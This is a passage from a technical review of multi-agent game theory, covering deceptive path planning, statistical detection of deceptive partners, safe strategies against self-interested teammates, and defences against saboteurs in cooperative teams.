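| Shortest path | 100% | 100% |
| Midway between the buildings, then to the goal | 50% | 50% |
| Via the other building | 0% | 100% |

Simulation works best against a naive thief, but a thief who knows the rule can work out the true goal from the false one. Dissimulation hides the goal from both thieves, since the first part of the route is the same for either destination. Masters and Sardina describe an experiment with reconnaissance drones that used the same idea on a larger scale. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, not just the one they were scouting, so even after watching them the defender had to treat all the roads as equally likely.

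A detour helps only if the observer has to commit before the agent passes the last deceptive point. If the thief could wait until the robot was three steps from its goal, the robot would already be past that point. No route would then hide the goal, so the robot would do best to take the shortest one.

Most planners still don't model such an observer. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, mention earlier work that alters the path according to a model of how an adversary intervenes, but their own planner assumes a passive observer who expects optimal paths. Its advance is to plan only a few steps at a time, so that one or more travellers can change their decoys or the amount of deception on the way. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, say that earlier methods also assume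 the traveller can see the whole environment and has a perfect model of it.

### Observers who learn from repeated encounters

An observer who meets the same traveller often enough can work out the rule it follows. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, using 400 encounters on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with five possible goals, and repeated the sequence 100 times.

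Their observer is a neural network that first trains on non-deceptive shortest paths. In each encounter, it receives the first 40% to 60% of the traveller's path and assigns a probability to every goal. It then receives the full path and the true goal, and updates slightly. Unlike Masters and Sardina's recogniser, it can learn to associate a particular detour with the goal that usually follows it.

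Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model deceived the observer well at first because its paths looked nothing like the training data. But its routes hardly changed, and the observer gradually learned to recognise them. A later version of the model failed in the same way. A traveller that adjusted its behaviour after every encounter also failed, because it always adapted to the observer it had just met, which had already changed by the next encounter.

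Cao and colleagues' own method adds a slower adjustment every two encounters, which changes the behaviour from which the traveller starts adapting and helps it cope better with an observer who keeps learning. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer assigned a lower probability to this traveller's true goal than to any other traveller's, though its paths were slightly longer. Its routes had become much more varied by the end, while those of the traveller with only the quick adjustment stayed close together. The advantage largely disappeared when the slower adjustment came after every encounter, and the traveller reacted late when it came too rarely.

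The next test used the observer's guesses to direct a pursuit. Pirates headed for the goal the observer thought most likely and tried to catch the traveller on the way. The researchers tested travellers and observers taken after 50, 200 and 400 encounters, with 100 trials for each combination. Every traveller became easier to catch as its observer gained experience, but the one using the new method had the lowest capture rate at each stage, and its rate rose most slowly.

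It is less certain why the method works. Cao and colleagues prove that it anticipates the observer's learning, but the proof relies on a second-order term, which measures how the traveller's path changes the observer's next update. Their experiments left out second-order terms to save computation, so the proof may not explain the results. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the true goal changes between encounters. If it stays the same, an observer could learn to name it without looking at the path.

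The new method also depends on the traveller receiving, after each encounter, the exact probability that the observer gave to each goal. A real adversary would not reveal these probabilities, so the traveller would have to infer them from the adversary's actions.

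## Can an agent detect that a partner is misleading it?

An agent can detect that a partner is imitating another type only from moves that the real type would be less likely to make. So if a partner copies a harmless habit until a high-stakes round, no test can expose it before that round. But while the imitation lasts, the partner treats the agent as the real type would. The extra harm starts when the partner stops imitating, and the agent then loses at most the stakes of each round until it reacts.

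Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that a deceiver must leave its role at some point to profit, because until then the agent is already playing the best response to its moves. This is true of the mimic, but a flexible partner who feigns stubbornness can profit without leaving the role, because the best response to a stubborn partner is the generous offer the deceiver wants. Watching such a partner more closely won't help, so the agent can only make the pretence less profitable.

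### How much a bad move proves

Suppose an agent orders goods from a supplier every round and pays 3 units in advance. It makes a profit of 1 unit if the goods arrive and loses its payment if they don't. An honest supplier fails to deliver 5% of the time by mistake, while a hostile one never delivers. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its supplier has just turned hostile.

A hostile supplier is 20 times as likely as an honest one to miss a delivery, so one miss raises the odds of hostility from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%. A second miss in a row raises the probability to 80%, and a third to 99%. Ordering is profitable on average while the probability is below about 21%, so the agent should keep ordering after one miss and stop after two in a row. The table shows what different stopping rules cost.

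| Agent stops after | Probability of hostility by then | Payments lost to a hostile supplier | Average rounds before an honest supplier triggers the rule | Chance that an honest supplier triggers it within 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 17% | 1 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| 2 misses in a row | 80% | 2 | 420 | 91% |
| 3 misses in a row | 99% | 3 | 8,420 | 11% |

These losses are small because every order is the same size. If one order is 50 times larger than usual, a patient supplier can deliver reliably until then and keep that payment without delivering. The agent loses 150 units, and its estimated probability that the supplier is hostile rises only to 17%. Stopping after a single missed delivery would not have saved the money. If the supplier then goes back to delivering, the theft looks like one honest mistake.

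### Small departures

A partner can also depart from its role so slightly that the agent takes a long time to notice. The standard tool for detecting a change is the CuSum procedure, which keeps a running score. Each observation raises the score if it is more likely under the changed behavior than under the original behavior, and lowers it otherwise. The score never falls below zero, and the procedure raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

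If the change is of a fixed size, the average delay before detection is roughly

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. Because of the logarithm, the agent can make false alarms much rarer without waiting much longer. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that this breaks down against an adversary who knows $\gamma$. By making its departure smaller as $\gamma$ grows, the adversary can make the delay grow in proportion to $\gamma$ itself. The agent then takes about as long to catch a real deceiver as to accuse an honest partner.

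Suppose the supplier raises its failure rate from 5% to 10%, and the agent accepts one false alarm per 1,000 rounds. Even if the agent knows exactly what change to look for, the standard approximation gives a detection delay of about 100 rounds. By then the supplier has kept about five extra payments, more than it could have taken by refusing to deliver under any of the rules in the table.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) also measures damage as the size of the departure multiplied by the delay. In the supplier example, the maximum damage from a steady, well-hidden departure grows roughly with the square root of $\gamma$. It is about five payments when false alarms come every 1,000 rounds and about 50 when they come every 100,000.

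Earlier work on learning agents mostly looked for complete changes of strategy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes one method that repeatedly learns a new model of the opponent and compares it with the old one. If the two differ too much, the agent discards both and starts learning again. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) points out that such methods assume the opponent keeps each strategy for several episodes. In the experiments of *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner could switch again before the agent had adjusted. A partner that knows how long the agent takes to relearn can time its switches to exploit that delay.

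### Tests the agent can check every round

CuSum requires a description of what the partner might change to. An agent can instead test whether the partner is still following the strategy the agent attributes to it. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that Bayesian beliefs aren't enough for this, because they can settle on the wrong type. This happened to the learner that never considered "always paper".

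A test needs to check the order of a partner's moves as well as their frequency. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) combines a test of frequencies with a test of order, which counts *runs*, or unbroken stretches of the same move. An opponent who cycles through paper, rock and scissors passes the frequency test but produces 50 runs in 50 rounds, compared with about 34 for random play. Ganzfried applied the combined test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected the hypothesis that the player chose evenly and independently at random for 195 of them, of whom 168 failed only the test of order.

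Ganzfried suggests that an agent should play its equilibrium strategy at first and start exploiting only if the opponent fails the test. This keeps the agent from acting on chance patterns in a strong opponent's play, but an opponent can fail the test on purpose to bait the agent into exploiting it.

Ganzfried's test also assumes a fixed number of observations. If an agent repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every round, it will almost certainly accuse an honest partner eventually. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. In the supplier example, the agent could bet an imaginary stake of 1 that the failure rate has doubled to 10%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each delivery multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the supplier is honest,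 the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the agent can't expect to make money. The chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the match lasts and however often the agent checks.

Gauthier and colleagues use such bets to test whether players are in equilibrium. The stake grows whenever another action would have earned a player more. They also give an upper limit on the average time to detection. This limit roughly quadruples when the gain that a player is missing is halved. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how large the gain is, because it can spread its stake over many bets.

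The guarantees assume that players draw their moves from the same strategy in every round. A patient deceiver violates this assumption by building up a good record first. If the supplier's failure rate is 10% from the start, the bet reaches 20 after about 150 rounds. But if the supplier is honest for 1,000 rounds, the bet typically shrinks to less than a ten-millionth of its starting value. After the supplier changes, the bet takes about 950 more rounds to reach 20. CuSum avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

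*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trade-off when players use tests to enforce cooperation. The players agree on a mixed strategy for each player, but they see only one another's moves. If a test finds enough evidence that someone has broken the agreement, the others punish that player for the rest of the game.

One version of their scheme tests the whole history continuously. It limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but works only against players who deviate in the same way throughout. The other version divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately, so a long good record can't hide later cheating. It deters any pattern of deviation but gives up the overall limit on false punishment. A single false alarm leads to permanent punishment, and if each block has a 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 100 blocks is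 63%.

### Modelling what the partner wants the agent to believe

Statistical tests check for unusual behaviour without modelling the partner's reasons for it. *AVCORP* (2026) argues that detecting deception also requires modelling what the partner wants the agent to believe and why. This makes the model recursive, because the agent has to model a partner who is modelling the agent.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated this with a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller watches, then sets prices for one more purchase. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

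Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. For simplicity, this example assumes that buyers always choose the better option, though the simulated ones sometimes made mistakes. A naive buyer walks to the orange. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer, and charges 9 for the next one. A buyer who foresees this eats the apple instead, which leaves it 1 unit worse off. If the seller believes that this choice shows the buyer's true preference, its best price for the orange is 4.75, so the buyer pays 4.25 less.

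A seller one level deeper knows that any buyer would choose such a nearby apple, so it learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. It is no longer misled, but it still doesn't know what the buyer prefers, so it sells an orange for 5 that it could have sold for 9. It does trust a buyer who walks to the distant fruit, because faking that preference would require a longer walk. The next deeper buyer, who anticipates this scepticism, found only a few small tricks, mostly when the fruits were about equally far away.

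An extra level of reasoning protects the agent only against partners shallower than itself. The sceptical seller can recognise a buyer who is trying to fool a naive seller, because it has a model of that buyer. It has no model of a buyer who plans around a sceptical seller, so it mistakes that buyer's moves for those of a simpler one. Adding another level to the seller fixes this, but a buyer who plans around the new seller can still mislead it. Extra levels also require much more computation. With $M$ candidate models at each of $k$ levels, the agent has to solve about $M^k$ planning problems, which is 100,000 for ten models and five levels.

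*ℵ-IPOMDP* proposes a way to protect agents from partners who reason more deeply than the agents can model. Its agents play a 12-round ultimatum game, in which a sender offers part of one unit and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver knows of senders who make random offers and simple senders who raise an offer after a refusal. A deeper sender pretends to be random by opening with a fairly high offer and then making low ones. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a receiver using Bayes' rule never counts the low offers as evidence that the sender isn't random. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

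The paper's defence adds two checks. The first compresses the record of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. A sequence that repeats the same low offer compresses much better than random offers. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would have earned from each known type. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that its partner is outside its model. It then plays its safe strategy in a zero-sum game, or refuses every further offer in the ultimatum game.

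With one choice of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender knew about the checks and still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more to avoid triggering them. Alon and colleagues found no settings that worked best against every sender. Strict settings often led the receiver to reject senders that really were random, and some cut its earnings against a deceiver by more than half. They also note that the agent should guard against betrayal in the last round, when it can no longer threaten to refuse later offers.

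### Responding to suspicion

After one missed delivery, the supplier is still 83% likely to be honest, so the agent needs a response that does little harm if its suspicion is wrong. The surest protection is a safe strategy, which here means not ordering. In a zero-sum game, playing safe gives up only what the agent might have gained by exploiting its opponent, but in trade both sides lose the benefits of dealing with each other. If the agent stops for good after two misses in a row, it will end nine out of ten honest relationships within 1,000 rounds. If it pauses for ten rounds instead, it loses only about 2% of its rounds with an honest supplier, but a hostile supplier can take two payments every 12 rounds.

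The agent loses less by lowering the stakes. If it cuts its next order to a tenth of the usual size, it loses 0.3 units instead of 3 on another missed delivery, and it can still soon identify a supplier that never delivers. Small orders can't expose a patient deceiver, however, who will deliver them reliably while waiting for a large one. A cap on order size limits what such a supplier can take, provided the agent doesn't keep raising the cap as its trust grows.

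The agent can also protect itself without detecting deception, by demanding a signal that a deceiver would find too costly. Before paying 150 units for the large order, it could require the supplier to deposit 150 with a third party they both trust, who would give the deposit to the agent if the goods didn't arrive. A supplier planning to keep the payment would gain nothing. An honest supplier that fails to deliver 5% of the time by mistake would lose 7.5 units on average, which the agent could offset by paying a slightly higher price.

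False alarms can also come from reasoning too deeply. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated a receiver in the ultimatum game that expected senders to feign randomness. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a receiver that reasoned less deeply needed two.

The deeper receiver did worse against the simple senders that start low and raise their offers only after a refusal. It expected a deceiver to open with a higher offer, so it mistook these senders for random ones. Since refusing a random sender achieves nothing, it accepted most offers and earned little. A few refusals would have shown that the sender could improve its offers, but given its belief, the receiver had no reason to try.

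## What does safety mean when the partner is a teammate?

Planning for the worst case makes sense against an opponent because whatever hurts the agent helps the opponent. A teammate who hurt the agent would also hurt itself. In the game where two friends each gain 1 if they choose the same one of two cafés, tossing a coin guarantees the agent 1/2 on average. Suppose the agent's model gives the friend a 90% chance of choosing the café by the river. Going there earns 0.9 on average if the model is right, but 0 if the friend always goes to the other café.

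An agent that used the zero-sum version of the restricted Nash response would toss the coin whenever $p$ was below about 0.56. With a friend who fits the model, it would give up 0.4 a round to protect itself against a friend who deliberately avoids it, even though avoiding it would earn that friend nothing either.

The main danger with a friend is an honest mistake. The agent can often correct a mistake after one missed meeting, but the friend may be adjusting at the same time. If each always goes to the café where the other went last, they will swap places forever. If each instead stays or switches with equal probability, they will meet in two more rounds on average.

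In mixed-motive games, the agent also has to guard against deception, but if it treats the partner as an enemy, it gives up what the two could have gained together.

### Planning for a self-interested partner

Damer and Gini distinguish a partner who pursues its own interests from one who tries to do harm. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, has two parameters. The *prediction weight* $w$ is the probability that the partner follows the agent's model $m$. Otherwise, the method assumes that the partner best-responds to the agent's strategy, as if the agent had committed to it. The *risk factor* $r$ is the most that the agent's expected payoff may fall below its safety value $v$, whatever the partner does.

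For each partner action $b$, the agent solves

$$\max_s\ w\,u(s,m)+(1-w)\,u(s,b)$$

subject to two conditions: $b$ must be a best response to $s$ for the partner, and $u(s,a)\ge v-r$ must hold for every partner action $a$. This gives one linear programme per partner action, and the agent plays the best of the solutions.

Damer and Gini illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors. The moves form a ring in the order rock, Spock, paper, lizard, scissors, and each beats the two before it. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Both players also gain half a point if their moves are neighbours on the ring, and both lose half a point if their moves differ but are not neighbours. In equilibrium, both play each move with equal probability and average 0.

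Suppose the agent predicts rock. The table compares three strategies.

| Agent's strategy | If the partner plays rock | If the partner best-responds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% Spock, 40% scissors | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Spock is the best response to rock, but a self-interested partner would answer Spock with paper. Mixing in enough scissors makes rock as good for the partner as paper, and slightly more makes rock strictly better. The partner then averages about 0.3, so both players do better than in equilibrium. A method based only on the prediction and the worst case would not aim for this outcome.

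When $r$ is 1.5, which allows any of these strategies, the agent plays the mixture if $w$ is below 0.6 and always plays Spock if it is above. Switching to Spock gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 if the partner best-responds. Damer and Gini prove that at any value of $w$ where the agent switches strategies, the ratio of gain to loss is $(1-w)/w$, which is two thirds here. When $r$ is zero, the agent must play all five moves with equal probability, whatever $w$ is.

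The worst-case condition can become useless if the partner has a punishing move, meaning one that gives the agent a bad result whatever the agent does. Suppose the friend in the café game can also stay at home. The agent's safety value drops from 1/2 to 0, and every strategy now meets the condition even with $r$ at zero, including going to the river café every time. Damer and Gini therefore don't use Safe Policy Selection in games of this kind. The prediction weight still has an effect because it makes the agent consider what the friend would want to do.

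In their experiments, the agent set $r$ by the rule in Safe Policy Selection and set $w$ by comparing how well the prediction and self-interest explained the partner's past moves. In the five-move game, the agent needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding partner, and then did well by leading that partner. The researchers also tested the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains a point and the other loses one. Against a best-responding partner, Safe Policy Selection and plain best response drifted to naming 1. An agent that always named 10 would get at least 8, because the partner's best replies to 10 are 9 and 10.

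With the learned settings, the agent was slow to react to a partner who changed. One simulated partner watched for 50 rounds and then best-responded to what it had seen. By then the agent had built up a large risk factor and was confident that the partner was not best-responding, so it didn't adjust until its prediction changed.

### When caution rewards a threat

Damer and Gini's method needs a prediction of the partner's behaviour. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried instead assumes that the partner tries to hurt the agent with probability $q$ and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. The agent plays a best response to this mixture of behaviours. Every finite game has a safe equilibrium, but finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the agent has a model of the partner, that model can replace the hostile behaviour in the mixture.

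Ganzfried's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if both go straight, each loses 10. Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and loses 0.1 on average.

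If $q$ is below 10%, the agent keeps this strategy, because a self-interested driver still goes straight just often enough to bring the overall chance of meeting a driver who goes straight to 10%. Above 10%, the agent always swerves. This prevents a crash, but a self-interested driver who knows the agent will swerve goes straight every time, so the agent loses 1 in each encounter and the other driver gains 1. A driver who can convince the agent that the chance of recklessness is above 10% benefits from the agent's caution, much like the partner who feigned stubbornness in bargaining.

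Intermediate values of $q$ can also require new strategies. In a security game with three targets, Ganzfried found that the defender should play its Nash equilibrium strategy when $q$ is below 31% and its maximin strategy when $q$ is above 57%. Between these values, a third strategy is in equilibrium.

### Training for unfamiliar teammates

Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) write in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* that teammates in this field may have extra goals of their own, but that these never conflict. The researchers trained neural networks to make soup with partners who worked at different speeds. The networks were not explicitly trained to model their partners, but the researchers could still read a partner's speed from a network's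 memory. These readings were much less accurate for networks that had no control over which job their partner did. An agent can therefore depend on a partner model that its designers never built.

Researchers often train such an agent with an even mix of partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead choose the mix that is worst for the agent. As the agent trains, the algorithm moves probability towards the partners with whom the agent scores lowest. In theory, this process leads to the strategy with the highest worst-case score over the training partners. A second version moves probability towards the partners with whom the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between its score with a partner and the best possible score with that partner.

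Villin and his co-authors tested both versions on a three-round prisoner's dilemma and a cooking game. In each round of the dilemma, each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the cooking game, two players each earn 20 for every soup they deliver. The table gives the agents' scores with partners they had not met in training and with copies of themselves.

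| Training partners | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mix by score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Worst mix by regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Even mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Copies of itself | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117 | 7 | 368 |

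In the prisoner's dilemma, training to maximize the worst-case score produced an agent that mostly defects. The worst possible partner always defects, so the training mix contained only that partner and the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. Two copies that defect throughout score 3 each instead of 12, a regret of 9. With the partners from training, this agent averaged 7.69, compared with 8.54 for the agent trained on an even mix. Training to minimize regret avoids most of this problem because an agent that defects against a defector has no regret, so the algorithm doesn't concentrate on that partner.

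In the cooking game, the agent trained for the worst score had the best average as well as the best worst case, so robustness had no visible cost. The likely reason is that the researchers had chosen the range of partners to be varied but cooperative. The most difficult partner in the kitchen still offered something to learn, which a pure defector does not. (The cooking results average only three training runs.)

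The theory gives little protection with new partners. Villin and colleagues bound how much the worst score can fall if each new partner is close to some training partner, but the bound grows with the square of the game's length. For the test partners in the three-round dilemma, it allows the worst score to fall by 11.25 from 3, although scores can't go below zero and the measured worst score didn't fall at all.

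Training against an adversary can also fail when the adversary can refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this *self-sabotage*, where agents that share a payoff learn to ruin the game instead of exposing a weakness. Other researchers have tried to prevent it by mixing in situations from normal play or by narrowing the adversary's options. The paper proposes a general framework for ruling it out.

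### Guarantees from recorded data

An agent can also refuse to act on a model until the data support it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) starts with records of past games, a list of candidate strategies for the agent and a list of possible teammate types. The designer sets a requirement, such as a minimum level of agreement with the teammates, and an acceptable chance δ of wrongly approving a strategy.

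The algorithm uses part of the data to estimate how the environment works and which type each teammate is. It uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence limit on how well each candidate meets the requirement. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those whose limit is high enough, or "No Solution" if there are none. A wrong guess about a teammate's type makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them, because the algorithm corrects each estimate with the recorded outcomes.

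In Chain World, three agents move along a chain of ten states only when they choose the same action. A method that picked the strategy with the highest estimated reward violated the requirement 10% to 25% of the time. The new algorithm never did, but with 20 recorded episodes it returned a strategy only about a quarter of the time, even with the less strict of two statistical tests. In a cooperative version of blackjack, it needed about 5,000 episodes to start returning strategies. In a foraging game with over 31,000 combinations of state and action, it returned an acceptable strategy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes. The less strict test occasionally approved a bad strategy in blackjack with very little data.

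The guarantee assumes that teammates behave as they did in the records and don't react to the agent's new strategy. A human colleague who slows down around an unfamiliar robot would break that assumption.

### Partners who adapt

In repeated games, no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every partner who adapts, even when each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

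The café game shows how this can happen. Suppose one possible friend will always meet the agent at the café by the river if the agent goes there in the first round, but will otherwise choose a café by coin toss for the rest of the match. Another possible friend does the same with the other café. If the agent knew which friend it had, it could meet that friend every time. Otherwise it has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves it with an average of 1/2 a round for the rest of the match. The best average it can guarantee is 0.75 a round, by guessing at random. With ten cafés and ten such friends, this falls to 0.19. Observing the friend carefully doesn't help, because the agent's first move has already determined how the friend will behave.

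These friends behave strangely, since they give up their own payoff over one missed meeting. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts rationally. Liu and colleagues' memory condition, that the influence of old moves must fade, also excludes these friends.

DiGiovanni and Tewari avoid the problem by guaranteeing good results against only three kinds of partner. A *bounded-memory* partner responds to the last few rounds by a fixed rule and has some chance of taking any action in any situation, so no mistake by the agent has permanent effects. A *follower* learns a best response once the agent settles on a strategy, if that response gives it a reward it considers fair. Against an *adversarial* partner, which may do anything, the algorithm has only a worst-case guarantee.

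The LAFF algorithm has a separate strategy for each kind of partner. Its strategies include demanding the larger share and offering an equal deal. It starts with the strategy that would earn the most if the partner were the kind that strategy is designed for. If the average payoff stays too far below what the strategy should earn, LAFF switches to the next most promising one. The allowed gap shrinks as evidence accumulates. As a result, the total shortfall against the benchmark for each kind of partner grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

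The harder task is to learn a best response without rewarding partners who exploit the agent. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, both players earn 0.5 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player earns 0.25 and the other earns 1. A partner who never yields can therefore earn 1 a round against any agent that learns to best-respond. Taking turns would give each player an average of 0.625 a round. When LAFF detects signs of exploitation, it switches to a strategy that enforces a fair deal of this kind. If the partner breaks the deal, LAFF holds the partner's payoff to its safety value for several rounds. A partner who keeps trying to exploit the agent therefore falls further behind the fair payoff every round.

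A deal is enforceable in this way only if the punishment costs the partner more than it can gain by cheating. If the agent remembers $K$ rounds and the deal gives the partner $u_2$ a round, the condition is

$$K u_2\ \ge\ K v_2+g+\epsilon,$$

where $v_2$ is the partner's safety value, $g$ is the most it can gain from a single deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The punishment also hurts the agent. Against a partner who truly can't yield, the agent earns 0 instead of 0.25 in each round when it refuses to give way. The method also requires both players to know all the payoffs.

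### Teams that may contain a saboteur

Some teams include a member who doesn't share the goal, such as a robot under an attacker's control. Guarding against every teammate can lose far more than the sabotage would. Suppose an agent can work with a teammate on a job worth 10 points if the teammate helps and 0 if it doesn't, or work alone for 4. Working together scores higher on average unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 60%. An agent that always plans for the worst works alone, so it loses 6 points whenever the teammate would have helped.

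*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats sabotage as a hidden type. Each agent updates its belief about which teammate, if any, is the saboteur, and acts on that belief. During training, the researchers gave a neural network the true types so that it could learn to infer them from behaviour. They tested the agents in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle. For each test, they took control of one agent and trained it to do as much damage as possible to the others.

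In the battle, some ordinary agents followed a saboteur away from the fight and left a teammate to face three enemies alone. Agents trained to be cautious, but without beliefs about their teammates, sometimes retreated because they expected help from a saboteur who was moving towards them. Li and colleagues' agents performed about as well as agents who were told the saboteur's identity. Without a saboteur, they did about as well as agents trained by a standard method that doesn't guard against one, so guarding against sabotage did little harm to honest teams in these three games.

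Only one agent could be a saboteur in each game, and it couldn't change sides during play. Li and colleagues also prove that acting on beliefs eventually does at least as well as acting on the initial odds, but the proof relies on the beliefs converging to the truth. A saboteur who cooperates until a critical moment can prevent that convergence, as the mimic did in earlier examples.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) shows that no learning algorithm can solve this problem from results alone. In its model, a central planner gives each team member an action, and hidden saboteurs may replace the actions they are given. The planner sees the results but not the replacements. Suppose it can choose between two routes that have each earned 0.5 so far. A saboteur could reduce one route's payoff to 0 but hasn't yet done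 so. The records look the same whichever route is vulnerable, so any rule for choosing a route will pick the vulnerable one at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

Sun and Wang's own algorithm can learn to do well against the sabotage that actually occurs, without identifying the saboteurs. Over $K$ episodes, its total expected shortfall grows at most in proportion to $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero as $K$ grows. But the algorithm's security can still fall short by the difference between the damage the saboteurs did and the damage they could have done. The result also assumes that the algorithm can approximately solve a demanding planning problem in each episode.

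Whether randomising helps a planner defend against a saboteur depends on what the saboteur knows. Randomising can be essential if the saboteur has to act without seeing the plan, but the planner gains nothing from it if the saboteur sees the plan before acting.

A teammate may also free-ride without wanting the team to fail. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures the free-rider's advantage with a score that is about 1 when free-riding brings no benefit and equals the size of the team when everyone else gives way. Agents trained against a fixed free-rider allowed scores of 1.8 to 2.2. Training against a free-rider that learned to exploit them reduced the score to between 1.2 and 1.5, with no clear difference between training schemes. In teams of six, a lone free-rider did best, because several free-riders left less for one another to take.

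*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that a single saboteur did little harm to teams of language models. This may be because the teams tend to seek consensus, which dilutes bad advice but also dilutes expert advice, making them worse at their task.

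## Should an agent play an equilibrium or respond to its model by default?

An agent with a partner model can respond to that model or play an equilibrium strategy, which it works out from the rules and payoffs alone. Bounded-loss methods such as restricted Nash responses lie between the two, but their designer still has to decide how much to trust the model before much evidence has come in. That decision depends on which option the agent should treat as its default and what should make it switch.

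### The case for equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. The agent needs no data to find one. The opponent also can't teach the agent anything false, because the strategy doesn't change in response to what the opponent does. Each of these three claims has limits.

The guarantee does not hold in games that aren't zero-sum, as the game of Chicken in *Safe Equilibrium* shows. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and loses 0.1 on average. The other driver can go straight every time without doing any worse, but the agent's average loss then rises to 1.9. The agent could have limited its loss to 1 by always swerving.

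Chicken also has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and lose 10. This mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) concludes that in other games there is no compelling theoretical reason to compute one equilibrium and keep playing it.

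The claim that equilibrium needs no model also depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the agent can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own. In a mixed-motive game, it has to know or guess what the partner wants. John Harsanyi's *Bayesian equilibrium* handles this uncertainty, but *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains that it requires the players' beliefs about one another to be consistent with a common prior, as though chance had drawn each player from a population whose make-up everyone knows. An agent that assumes this is still using a model of its partner, but it models the partner's payoffs instead of its behaviour.

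The third premise holds in every game because a fixed strategy does not change in response to the opponent's play. An agent that randomises evenly in rock-paper-scissors will therefore keep doing so even after its opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row.

### The case for responding to the model

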